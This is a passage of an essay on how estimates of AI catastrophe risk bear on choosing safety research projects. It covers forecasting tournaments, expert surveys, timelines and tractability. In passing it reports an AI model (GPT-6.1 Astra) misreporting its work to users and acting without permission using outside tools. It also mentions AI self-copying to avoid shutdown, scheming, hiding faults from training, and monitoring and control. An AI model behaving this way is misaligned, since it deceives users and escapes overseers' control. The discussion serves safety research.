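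The expert panel's answers also bear on whether to work on AI at all. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Someone deciding whether to work on AI or pandemics might therefore learn more from watching the pace of AI progress than from refining an overall estimate of AI risk.

### A tournament to change people's minds

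People answer a survey in a few minutes, and they might agree more if they had months to compare their reasons. From June to October 2022, the institute tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made their own forecasts, then revised them over four stages while working in teams and writing up their arguments.

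The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but nobody can wait until 2100 to collect a prize. They asked participants to predict one another's forecasts as well, and rewarded those who did this best, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also paid for persuasive arguments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
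|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them put the probability at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more, which is at least 48 times as high.

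According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, knowing that no result would embarrass them for decades. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

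Participants have suggested more ordinary explanations. They argued in written comments, often with anonymous strangers. One waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the subject by then. About half of the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. The experts who signed up weren't typical, since 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

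The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought wording affected the tournament's participants less because they knew the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100.

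### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the 11 worried participants were all experts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

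Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this around 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, their estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

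These dates reflected different ideas about what usually happens. The sceptics started from the observation that the world tends to change slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that answering one of the top questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates. Sceptics cared most about evidence of lethal technologies and of AI that had visibly sought power, while the worried group cared most about evidence of progress in alignment research. A safety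 researcher who hopes to persuade sceptics might therefore do better with a convincing demonstration than with another theoretical argument.

### Who has been right so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

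Each of the four results favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. The factors multiply to about 65, but the results shouldn't count as four separate pieces of evidence because they all reflect the same surprise, that AI improved quickly. On the full set of questions, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. Participants with better short-term records did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

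If the superforecasters are wrong about the speed of AI progress, that also explains only part of the gap between their estimates and the AI experts'. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the superforecasters' median was still only a sixth of the experts' when both groups made the same assumption about timing.

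### Whether the sceptics lack information

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) examined whether experts disagree because they differ in what they know about AI safety. He surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. He did not ask for a probability. The answers divided the respondents into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and the other expected future AI to be an agent that might escape control.

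Many of the experts knew little about safety research. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew about scalable oversight were less likely than the others to think people could always turn off a badly behaved AI (15% against 41%).

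Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Some of this correlation may also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. When Field randomly assigned his respondents short passages to read, including two warnings about AI, their opinions hardly changed. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

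The institute's 2023 project is harder to reconcile with his explanation, because the sceptics in it spent 80 hours on the arguments, could explain them and still put the risk at 0.12%.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. In September 2026, Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such a number sounds scientific although no data support it. The article itself gives the deadline as 2030 instead of a decade away, which shows how easily people drop the conditions attached to a figure.

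The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a more detailed case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They note that an insurer can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons for AI, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people fear.

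A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the politics around it will develop.

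The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, but a forecaster's ordinary record provides very little evidence of how well they judge rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

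This argument is much stronger against an estimate of 1% than against one of 20%. By the same formulas, a forecaster who never went below 20% would stand out after roughly 600 forecasts under the first rule and 16,000 under the second. Even then, skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. They deliberately leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low. They are concerned about governments restricting people's freedom, and they think those who want restrictions must justify them. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that good policies should also help if the risk is high, and pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim restrictions on AI development would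 probably increase existential risk, which is a prediction about the same uncertain future.

### Decisions that imply a number

Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He said the institute's forecasting tournament was meant to make those forecasts explicit.

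Suppose a law would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, but its drawbacks would be as bad as half a percentage point of extra risk. The law is worth passing if the risk is above 5%. A government that accepts both estimates but rejects the law is acting as though the risk were 5% or lower, even if no minister has a number in mind.

Karger's argument shows that governments have to judge the risk, but not that they need a precise estimate. In this example, it makes no difference whether the risk is 1% or 3%. The argument also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about justification, because stating a guess openly doesn't give the public a better reason to accept it.

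A single probability also doesn't show how much of the estimate comes from ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one marked with a star and two blank. Someone might estimate the probability of rolling a star as one in three, based on the visible sides. But depending on the hidden sides, the probability could be as low as 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief, or as high as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between the two is due to ignorance.

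A 25% estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe could come from someone with strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, or someone with almost no evidence either way. Both might accept the same bet today, but the second person has much more to gain from investigating before making a choice that is hard to reverse.

### Whether the critique applies to choosing a project

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy, and say forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A researcher who chooses interpretability over evaluations doesn't restrict anyone's freedom or owe the public a justification. But the estimates are just as unreliable for that researcher, and so are some of the other numbers the choice depends on. For example, there is no set of past cases from which to estimate how much one more interpretability project would reduce the risk of extinction.

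Many priorities would stay the same even if P(doom) were badly wrong. Tournament participants were asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among different existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They may have thought that AI received too little attention for the size of the risk. When they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters ended up giving more to nuclear war than to AI.

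The 59 existential-risk leaders surveyed in 2026 gave a much higher median estimate, but on average they leaned slightly towards spending less of their community's resources on misaligned AI. Most of that leaning came from those who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more. When they chose which of 14 fields most needed significantly more money and people, technical safety research came tenth, well behind policy and advocacy.

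A researcher can also choose questions that can be answered sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones because these prove right or wrong soon enough to show who forecasts well. For instance, a researcher could predict whether a new monitoring method will catch a deliberately misaligned model, then run the test. The result won't establish the probability of catastrophe, but it may show whether the method is worth another year of work.

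### When it is worth finding out more

Before choosing a project, a researcher could investigate how high the risk is, but this is worthwhile only if the answer might change their choice. Suppose project A is worth 3 whether the risk is low or high, while project B is worth 1 if the risk is low and 4 if it is high.

| | Low risk | High risk | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
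| Option B | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Best option once the risk is known | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

A researcher who thinks the two cases are equally likely should choose A. If they could first learn which case is true, they would choose A when the risk is low and B when it is high, for an average of 3.5, so the information is worth 0.5. If B were worth only 2 in the high-risk case, A would be better in both cases and the information would be worth nothing, however uncertain the researcher was.

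The information is worth most to someone who is close to changing their mind. With the original numbers, B becomes the better choice once the chance of the high-risk case passes two-thirds, and at that point knowing the truth is worth 0.67. It is worth 0.05 to someone who gives the high-risk case a 5% chance and 0.2 to someone who gives it 90%.

Real investigations can be wrong. If the two cases are equally likely, a study that identifies the true one 80% of the time is worth 0.2. A study that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because it would not change the researcher's choice. Even after a high-risk result, B would be worth 2.8 on average, and the researcher should still choose A. The cruxes in the institute's 2023 project seem closer to the weaker study, since even one of the best would close only a twentieth of the gap.

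Investigating also takes time, and a researcher who spends three months of a two-year project on it loses an eighth of the project's value. A perfect answer would barely justify the delay, raising the expected result from 3 to 3.06, but the study that is right 80% of the time would lower it to 2.8. A funder supporting 100 researchers who face the same choice could fund one of them to do that study for everybody. Ignoring diminishing returns, the funder would gain about 20 from better choices and lose about 0.4 from that researcher's delay. A funder may therefore be right to investigate even when an individual researcher is right to start work without investigating.

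Joe Carlsmith made a large revision to his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, raising it from about 5% in 2021 to more than 10% in 2022. He was studying AI risk before the revision and continued afterwards.

On the log-odds curve, raising the estimate from 5% to 10% makes a small safety project 1.9 times as valuable. That might be enough to bring someone into the field, but it wouldn't change how small projects within it rank against each other. If Carlsmith's new figure was only slightly above 10%, it was still below the 13% at which taking care became better than racing in the earlier example, and the 20% at which a pause became worth having.

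The reason for a revision like this could matter more to a researcher than its size. Carlsmith had given a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI capable of seeking power, and a 40% chance that aligning it would be much harder than building a misaligned system that looked attractive to use. If he had become certain that such AI was coming, his 5% would have risen to about 8%, and the change would favour projects that can finish in time. Certainty that alignment was that hard would have raised it to about 12.5% and would favour looking for new methods.

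## What guides the choice of project when the overall estimate does not

When Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%, a reader named Mo Putera couldn't tell whether this changed any of Carlsmith's recommendations. In May 2023, Putera asked on LessWrong which concrete actions most alignment researchers agree depend on P(doom), and how precise the estimate has to be to decide on those actions. Knowing whether the risk is above or below some threshold might be enough, or people might have to distinguish 0.1% from 1% and 10%.

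He made up an example of the kind of answer he wanted. In it, racing to build AGI is acceptable if P(doom) is below 2% and should be a last resort if it is between 2% and 10%. Above 10%, nobody should race.

He wrote in *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, the version he later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the question had received no response. He had found only partial answers in published work. Harsimony's argument implied a single threshold, at about 1%. Shulman had named decisions that depend on the size of the risk but gave no thresholds.

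Researchers would struggle to agree on a list because they would first have to agree about how dangerous a rival is or how well a pause would work, as in the race and pause examples. One LessWrong commenter did say that he would act very differently if his P(doom) were below 20%, because different problems would then be holding up progress. A researcher could ask about those problems directly.

### Timelines

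The kind of list Putera wanted already existed for timelines. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had argued that people might be spending too much time discussing when AGI will arrive. A forum post written soon after ChatGPT's release replied that the date matters a lot for governance work, and listed what should change depending on whether AGI comes before or after 2030.

| If AGI arrives before 2030 | If AGI arrives later |
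|---|---|
| Work with the few companies already trying to build it | Work with national governments, which may be building it too |
| Recruit senior researchers and others who can contribute within a few years | Recruit students, who will take longer to contribute |
| Fund an essential organisation even if its founders aren't ideal | Wait a couple of years for better founders |
| Rely less on agreements among many parties, which take years | Build an AI safety community in China |

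Putera concluded that governance researchers don't need a precise date, because knowing which side of 2030 to plan for is enough.

The advice also depended on politics. The post suggested not publicising the danger if AGI was coming soon, because governments might then join the race. Within months, MIRI had decided that governments might listen. Jurkovic plans for a much shorter timeline than the one in the post, but he still wants people to lobby government as well as the companies.

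People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still need different plans. One researcher's plan for AGI by 2027 focused on monitoring, control and security because he assumed that companies would delay by three months at most and that governments wouldn't step in. A reader replied that a plan built around government action would look very different.

Another reader objected to talking about "a timeline", since nobody should be confident of a single date. If someone's best guess moves by two years, the probability that AGI arrives by any given year may change by only a few percentage points. The reader preferred to ask what would have helped if AGI arrived in, say, 2030.

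### Weighting each plan by date

A LessWrong commenter suggested that researchers write down their probabilities that AGI arrives in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date. They would then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk, multiply that by the probability of its date, and choose the plan with the highest result.

This shortcut leaves out what a plan would achieve if AGI arrived at a different time. The table gives invented values, in microdooms, for each plan at each arrival date. The last two columns show the expected value for someone who gives the three dates probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and for someone who gives them 65%, 25% and 10%.

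| Plan | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2042 | Expected value, later timeline | Expected value, earlier timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: improve a monitoring tool in six months | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Medium: develop a training method over three years | 0 | 20 | 12 | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| Slow: work out a new theory over ten years | 0 | 2 | 40 | 13.0 | 4.5 |

On the later timeline, the medium plan is slightly better than the slow plan, because it would still be useful if AGI took until 2042. The shortcut would rank the slow plan higher, at 12 (30% of 40) against 10 (50% of 20) for the medium plan.

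On the earlier timeline, the fast plan is best. If the other two dates keep the same relative probabilities as on the later timeline, the fast plan becomes better than the medium one once the probability of 2027 passes about 54%. A researcher therefore has reason to change plans if their estimate for 2027 rises from 50% to 60%, but not if it rises from 20% to 50%.

Funders already reason this way, though often without stating the probabilities. An advocate of reprogenetics, which might let parents have more intelligent children, says several funders have told him that AGI is coming too soon for the technology to matter. If the work takes 20 years to have an effect, a 90% chance of AGI within that time leaves a 10% chance that the work helps. If the chance of AGI is 40% instead, the work has a 60% chance of helping, which makes the same grant six times as valuable.

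### When the forecast moves

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts a great deal during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in AI 2027, their scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They later raised the figure to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

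Three months later the forecasts moved much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

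Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that large by November. The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they hadn't worked out why their model was wrong. But several simpler methods also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

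For someone choosing a project, this is like moving from the later timeline in the table to the earlier one. The fast plan gains about a third in value and the slow plan loses about two-thirds, although the likelihood of a catastrophe at any given date hasn't changed.

Slow projects may still be worth doing for two reasons. First, the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, though its authors call for one. If someone with the earlier timeline thinks there is a 10% chance that governments will delay AGI until about 2042, the slow plan is worth 8.0, the same as the fast one. Second, unfinished work may also have some value. Hubinger thinks people need experience of the hard problems to direct an automated researcher well. If the unfinished theory were worth 6 in 2027 instead of nothing, the slow plan would be worth 8.4 even without a slowdown, the same as the fast plan.

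A researcher who switched projects after every forecast in 2026 would probably have finished very little. Dividing a long project into stages that are useful on their own is safer. Suppose a two-year project is worth 24 units, with an even chance that only the first year's work will matter. Its average value is 12 if it produces nothing until the end, but 18 if half its value comes from results in the first year.

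### Tractability, neglectedness and fit

The values in that table also have to come from somewhere. One way to estimate what a newcomer would achieve is to multiply four numbers:

- how far the risk would fall if people solved the whole problem
- tractability, here the share of the problem that 1% more work would solve
- neglectedness, here the percentage that one more person adds to the work under way
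- fit, meaning how productive this person would be compared with an average newcomer

Suppose a researcher is choosing between monitoring AI agents and finding ways to check that countries are obeying an AI treaty.

| | Monitoring | Treaty checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk if people solve the problem | 2 points | 1 point |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more work | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| People already working on it | 200 | 20 |
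| Work added by one more person | 0.5% | 5% |
| Value of an average newcomer | 20 microdooms | 50 microdooms |

Treaty checks are a smaller and harder problem than monitoring, but an average newcomer would avert two and a half times as much risk there because the field has a tenth as many people. Someone who would be three times as productive as the average newcomer at monitoring, but only average at treaty checks, should still choose monitoring, where they would avert 60 microdooms rather than 50.

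P(doom) affects only the top row, and if it changes both figures there by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same. A mistake about fit or the number of people in a field can easily reverse the ranking.

Newcomers may underestimate their fit for technical work. The commenter who suggested planning for several dates thinks people overestimate how long they need to train, since several respected senior researchers have only a few years' experience. If so, the possibility that AGI will come soon rules out technical work for fewer people.

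Tractability is much more controversial. In one online discussion, two experienced researchers disagreed about incremental engineering, such as monitoring what models write in their reasoning. One thought it could substantially reduce the risk. The other wanted work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and thought almost nothing except interpretability and agent foundations was reliably good. The first assumed that the second's P(doom) was above 50%, and was surprised to learn that it wasn't.

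The assumption was reasonable on the log-odds curve, because someone near the middle should find many ways to improve the odds. The first researcher suggested an exception, in which there is a 70% chance that things are almost certain to go well and a 30% chance that they are almost certain to go badly. This resembles Eli's mix of scenarios. Or the other researcher may think that people are bad at telling which engineering work helps. Either way, a colleague who knew only his P(doom) would have wrongly predicted his research preferences.

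### Finding out early that an idea has failed

Projects also differ in how soon researchers can tell whether an idea works. Suppose a two-year project has a 25% chance of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds. A safer line of work is worth 20 a year, or 40 over the same period. Without feedback, the risky project has an expected value of 25. But if a test after six months shows whether the idea works, a researcher whose idea fails can spend the remaining 18 months on the safer work. The risky project is then worth 25 + 0.75 × 30 = 47.5, which makes it the better choice. If the test comes only after 18 months, the risky project is worth 32.5, so the safer work is better.

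Choosing projects for fast feedback favours experiments on current models over theory about future ones, which can be a mistake. Fast feedback is useful only if it measures the right thing. A training method's scores can improve every week because it is teaching the model to hide its faults, in which case the researcher would have learned more from a slower, harder test.

### The cost of solving alignment

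When the Future Fund offered prizes for changing its estimates of risk and timelines, a commenter pointed out that the fund had omitted tractability. The commenter thought it would be very hard to persuade the fund to lower its risk estimate from 15% to 1.5%, but much easier to change its estimate of the cost of solving alignment by a factor of ten. Either change would have the same effect on how much good a dollar does.

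For instance, if solving alignment costs $10 billion and would remove a 15% risk, each billion removes 1.5 percentage points of risk on average. That falls to 0.15 points if the risk is instead 1.5%, or if the cost is instead $100 billion.

The commenter offered only an intuition that estimates of how much work alignment needs are easier to change, but the comparison with steam engines and rockets supports it, because its figures for the total span a fifteenfold range. A funder this uncertain could reasonably revise its estimate a lot after one good study.

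The commenter added that if alignment costs only $1 billion, well within a fund's budget, the scarce resource may be the 20 years of senior staff time needed to choose the grants. A tenfold change in the financial cost would then have less than a tenfold effect.

An average cost can be misleading too. Suppose alignment is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $100 billion. A billion dollars then has an even chance of solving the whole problem, even though it is only 2% of the average cost of about $50 billion. A funder should therefore ask how likely the next billion is to be enough, as well as what the whole solution would cost on average.

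### What researchers think is worth funding

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has asked researchers to rate tractability directly. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety and security work, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents used two scales from 1 to 5 to rate areas that matched their expertise.

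Respondents rated each area's importance by how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey multiplied the two averages to get an overall score. The table shows the five highest-scoring areas, followed by four that respondents considered important but harder to advance.

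| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of the situation and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 |
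| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
| Securing the supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| Stopping a model from copying itself to other computers | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.0 |

Theoretical areas of machine learning ranked near the bottom, including the study of why networks with more adjustable parameters than training examples still work well on new data. These areas are different from theory aimed at alignment itself, such as MIRI's old research, so their low ranking is little evidence about whether that research was worthwhile.

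The ranking is much less exact than the scores make it look. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have come third. Respondents may also have favoured their own fields, which O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. A scale from 1 to 5 also can't show that one area is a hundred times as valuable as another.

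The definitions also favour quick work on near-term harms. An attack that kills 101 people meets the threshold for importance, so someone who cares mainly about extinction might rank the areas differently. The two-year limit counts against security engineering, where O'Brien and colleagues recommend programmes that last two to five years and cost more than $10 million. A five-year programme that began in 2025 would finish well after the first superhuman AI researcher appears, according to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast.

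*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a separate ranking by Irregular, shows a similar pattern. Many of the most important areas are also among the hardest, and they tend to need governments or large institutions. The most cost-effective areas are shared basics, such as common assessment methods and agreed ways to respond to incidents. So a small team and a government could agree about what matters most and still be right to work on different things.

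### A release that depended on two tests

Two of the survey's top areas, deception and the monitoring of agents, cover the kinds of behaviour that led OpenAI to cancel a release in September 2026. GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to launch in October, was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment testing, according to Zeff (2026) in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

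The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release safely. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead.

Nobody needed to settle P(doom) to interpret those results. Employees who put it at 5% and at 90% could all see that the new model was less honest than the old one, and would know which faults to work on next. They might still disagree about how good a model has to be before release. OpenAI's explanation is in the title of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and a person's view of the overall risk can affect where they would set that bar.

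Comparing a model with its predecessor isn't always enough either. If a new model deceives users at the same rate per task but does ten times as many unsupervised tasks, it will deceive them ten times as often.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The same tests would be more useful if an outside body could also require a company to act on them. So before spending a year on a new test, a researcher also has reason to check whether anyone will change a decision because of the result.

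### Questions that would redirect research

Finding something out is useful only if it could change what people do. Whether an alignment method still works on more capable models is a good question by this standard. Suppose a lie detector catches 90% of a small model's lies, 80% of a larger model's and 60% of the next one's. If the trend continues, it will catch fewer than half in the generation after that. Researchers should therefore look for a replacement now, and the company building the models would have a reason to delay the next one. If the detector had caught about 90% each time, researchers could instead work on making it cheaper and getting companies to use it.

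Pachocki's report that monitoring models' reasoning has become less effective at OpenAI is a real example of a method getting weaker. Other questions could also send people to different projects:

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Do models trained on long, real-world tasks start to seek power? | Study how to detect and correct this before companies do much more of the training | Move people to misuse and other dangers |
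| Can people recognise good AI research when there is no clear score? | Give AI systems more of the alignment research | Keep people in charge of choosing questions, and work on scalable oversight |
| Can inspectors tell whether a data centre is training a new model? | Campaign for a treaty that they could enforce | Build better inspection tools, and prepare for a future without a treaty |

A single experiment won't settle any of these. For example, a model may seek power only after much more training, so a test that finds no power-seeking would justify moving some researchers to other projects, but not the whole field.

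Under the plan for AGI by 2027, the main defence depends on whether models' written reasoning shows why they act as they do. Researchers can test this by preventing a model from writing out its reasoning, or by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. If the reasoning is reliable, monitoring it is the main defence and control is the backup. If a model does just as well without writing out its reasoning, or gives the same answer after a step is changed, control should become the main defence, and a team building tools to read models' reasoning should switch to working on limits that hold even when nobody can tell what a model is thinking.

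## How pessimism and optimism affect morale and recruitment

Estimates of P(doom) could affect how much safety research people do, as well as which kind, by drawing people into the field, driving them out or changing how hard they work. For example, a researcher might become too discouraged to finish a well-chosen project.

### Expecting to lose and trying to win

Optimism can mean expecting things to go well, or it can mean refusing to give up. A LessWrong commenter complained that people confuse the two, and gave the example of a school football captain who expects to lose to professionals but tries everything to win. The captain is an optimist only in the second sense. The commenter expects AI to go badly, because many of the problems look fatal, but works energetically on them anyway. An old motto for this attitude is "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will", which the Italian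 Marxist Antonio Gramsci took up from the French writer Romain Rolland.

Some safety researchers seem to keep up their morale despite being pessimistic. Another commenter describes colleagues so cheerful that a stranger would assume they expected a good outcome. When asked for their P(doom), these colleagues say they think humanity will probably die.

Still, a forecast can be a good reason to try less hard. A tennis player who expects to lose may sensibly save her strength for the next match. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone has no later chance to save her strength for, but she could do other things with the time that is left.

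### How pessimistic a safety researcher can be

A commenter on LessWrong argues that people can justify working on AI safety only if they assume the problem is at least somewhat tractable, which limits how pessimistic a safety researcher can reasonably be. For example, researchers need to be able to test ideas and learn from the results, which would be impossible if AI improved so suddenly that no earlier test applied. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic than this limit allows, and that people who agree with them should leave for other worthwhile work.

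The argument is right about tractability, because a project with no effect on the odds is worthless at any P(doom). It doesn't set a limit on P(doom) itself, and what a pessimist should do depends on the alternative. Suppose a researcher could either add d to the log-odds of surviving AI or remove a separate risk, c, that a pandemic kills everyone. Preventing the pandemic helps only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway, so it is worth about sc, while the safety project is worth about s(1 − s)d. Dividing both by s shows that the safety project is better when

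P(doom) × d > c

If d is 0.1 and c is 2 percentage points, safety work is better than the pandemic project at any P(doom) above 20%, including 99%. As the chance of survival falls below 50%, both projects lose value, but the pandemic project loses a larger share.

A very pessimistic researcher therefore has a reason to leave safety research only for something whose benefits come before the catastrophe, such as treating people who are ill now or spending more time with their children.

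### How an estimate can change effort

A high estimate can lead people to join the field because it shows how large the problem is, and accepting that the risk is real isn't always frightening. Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, remembers a "high" when she first accepted that existential risks were real, and therapists who treat people working on these risks told her this is common. Her guest Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking, thinks people enjoy having special knowledge, a meaningful job and a community that shares their concern.

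The same number can make effort seem pointless. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* attributes this to estimates that leave out what people do about the risk, which creates "a sense of fatalistic futility", as though P(doom) were a constant of nature. One LessWrong user argued that if doom is likely, hardly anyone can prevent it, so worrying about it does more harm than good, and he found this thought freeing. High estimates can also put people off because they sound false. A campaigner for a pause in AI development says newcomers often reject extreme claims of urgency, much as they would ignore a street preacher.

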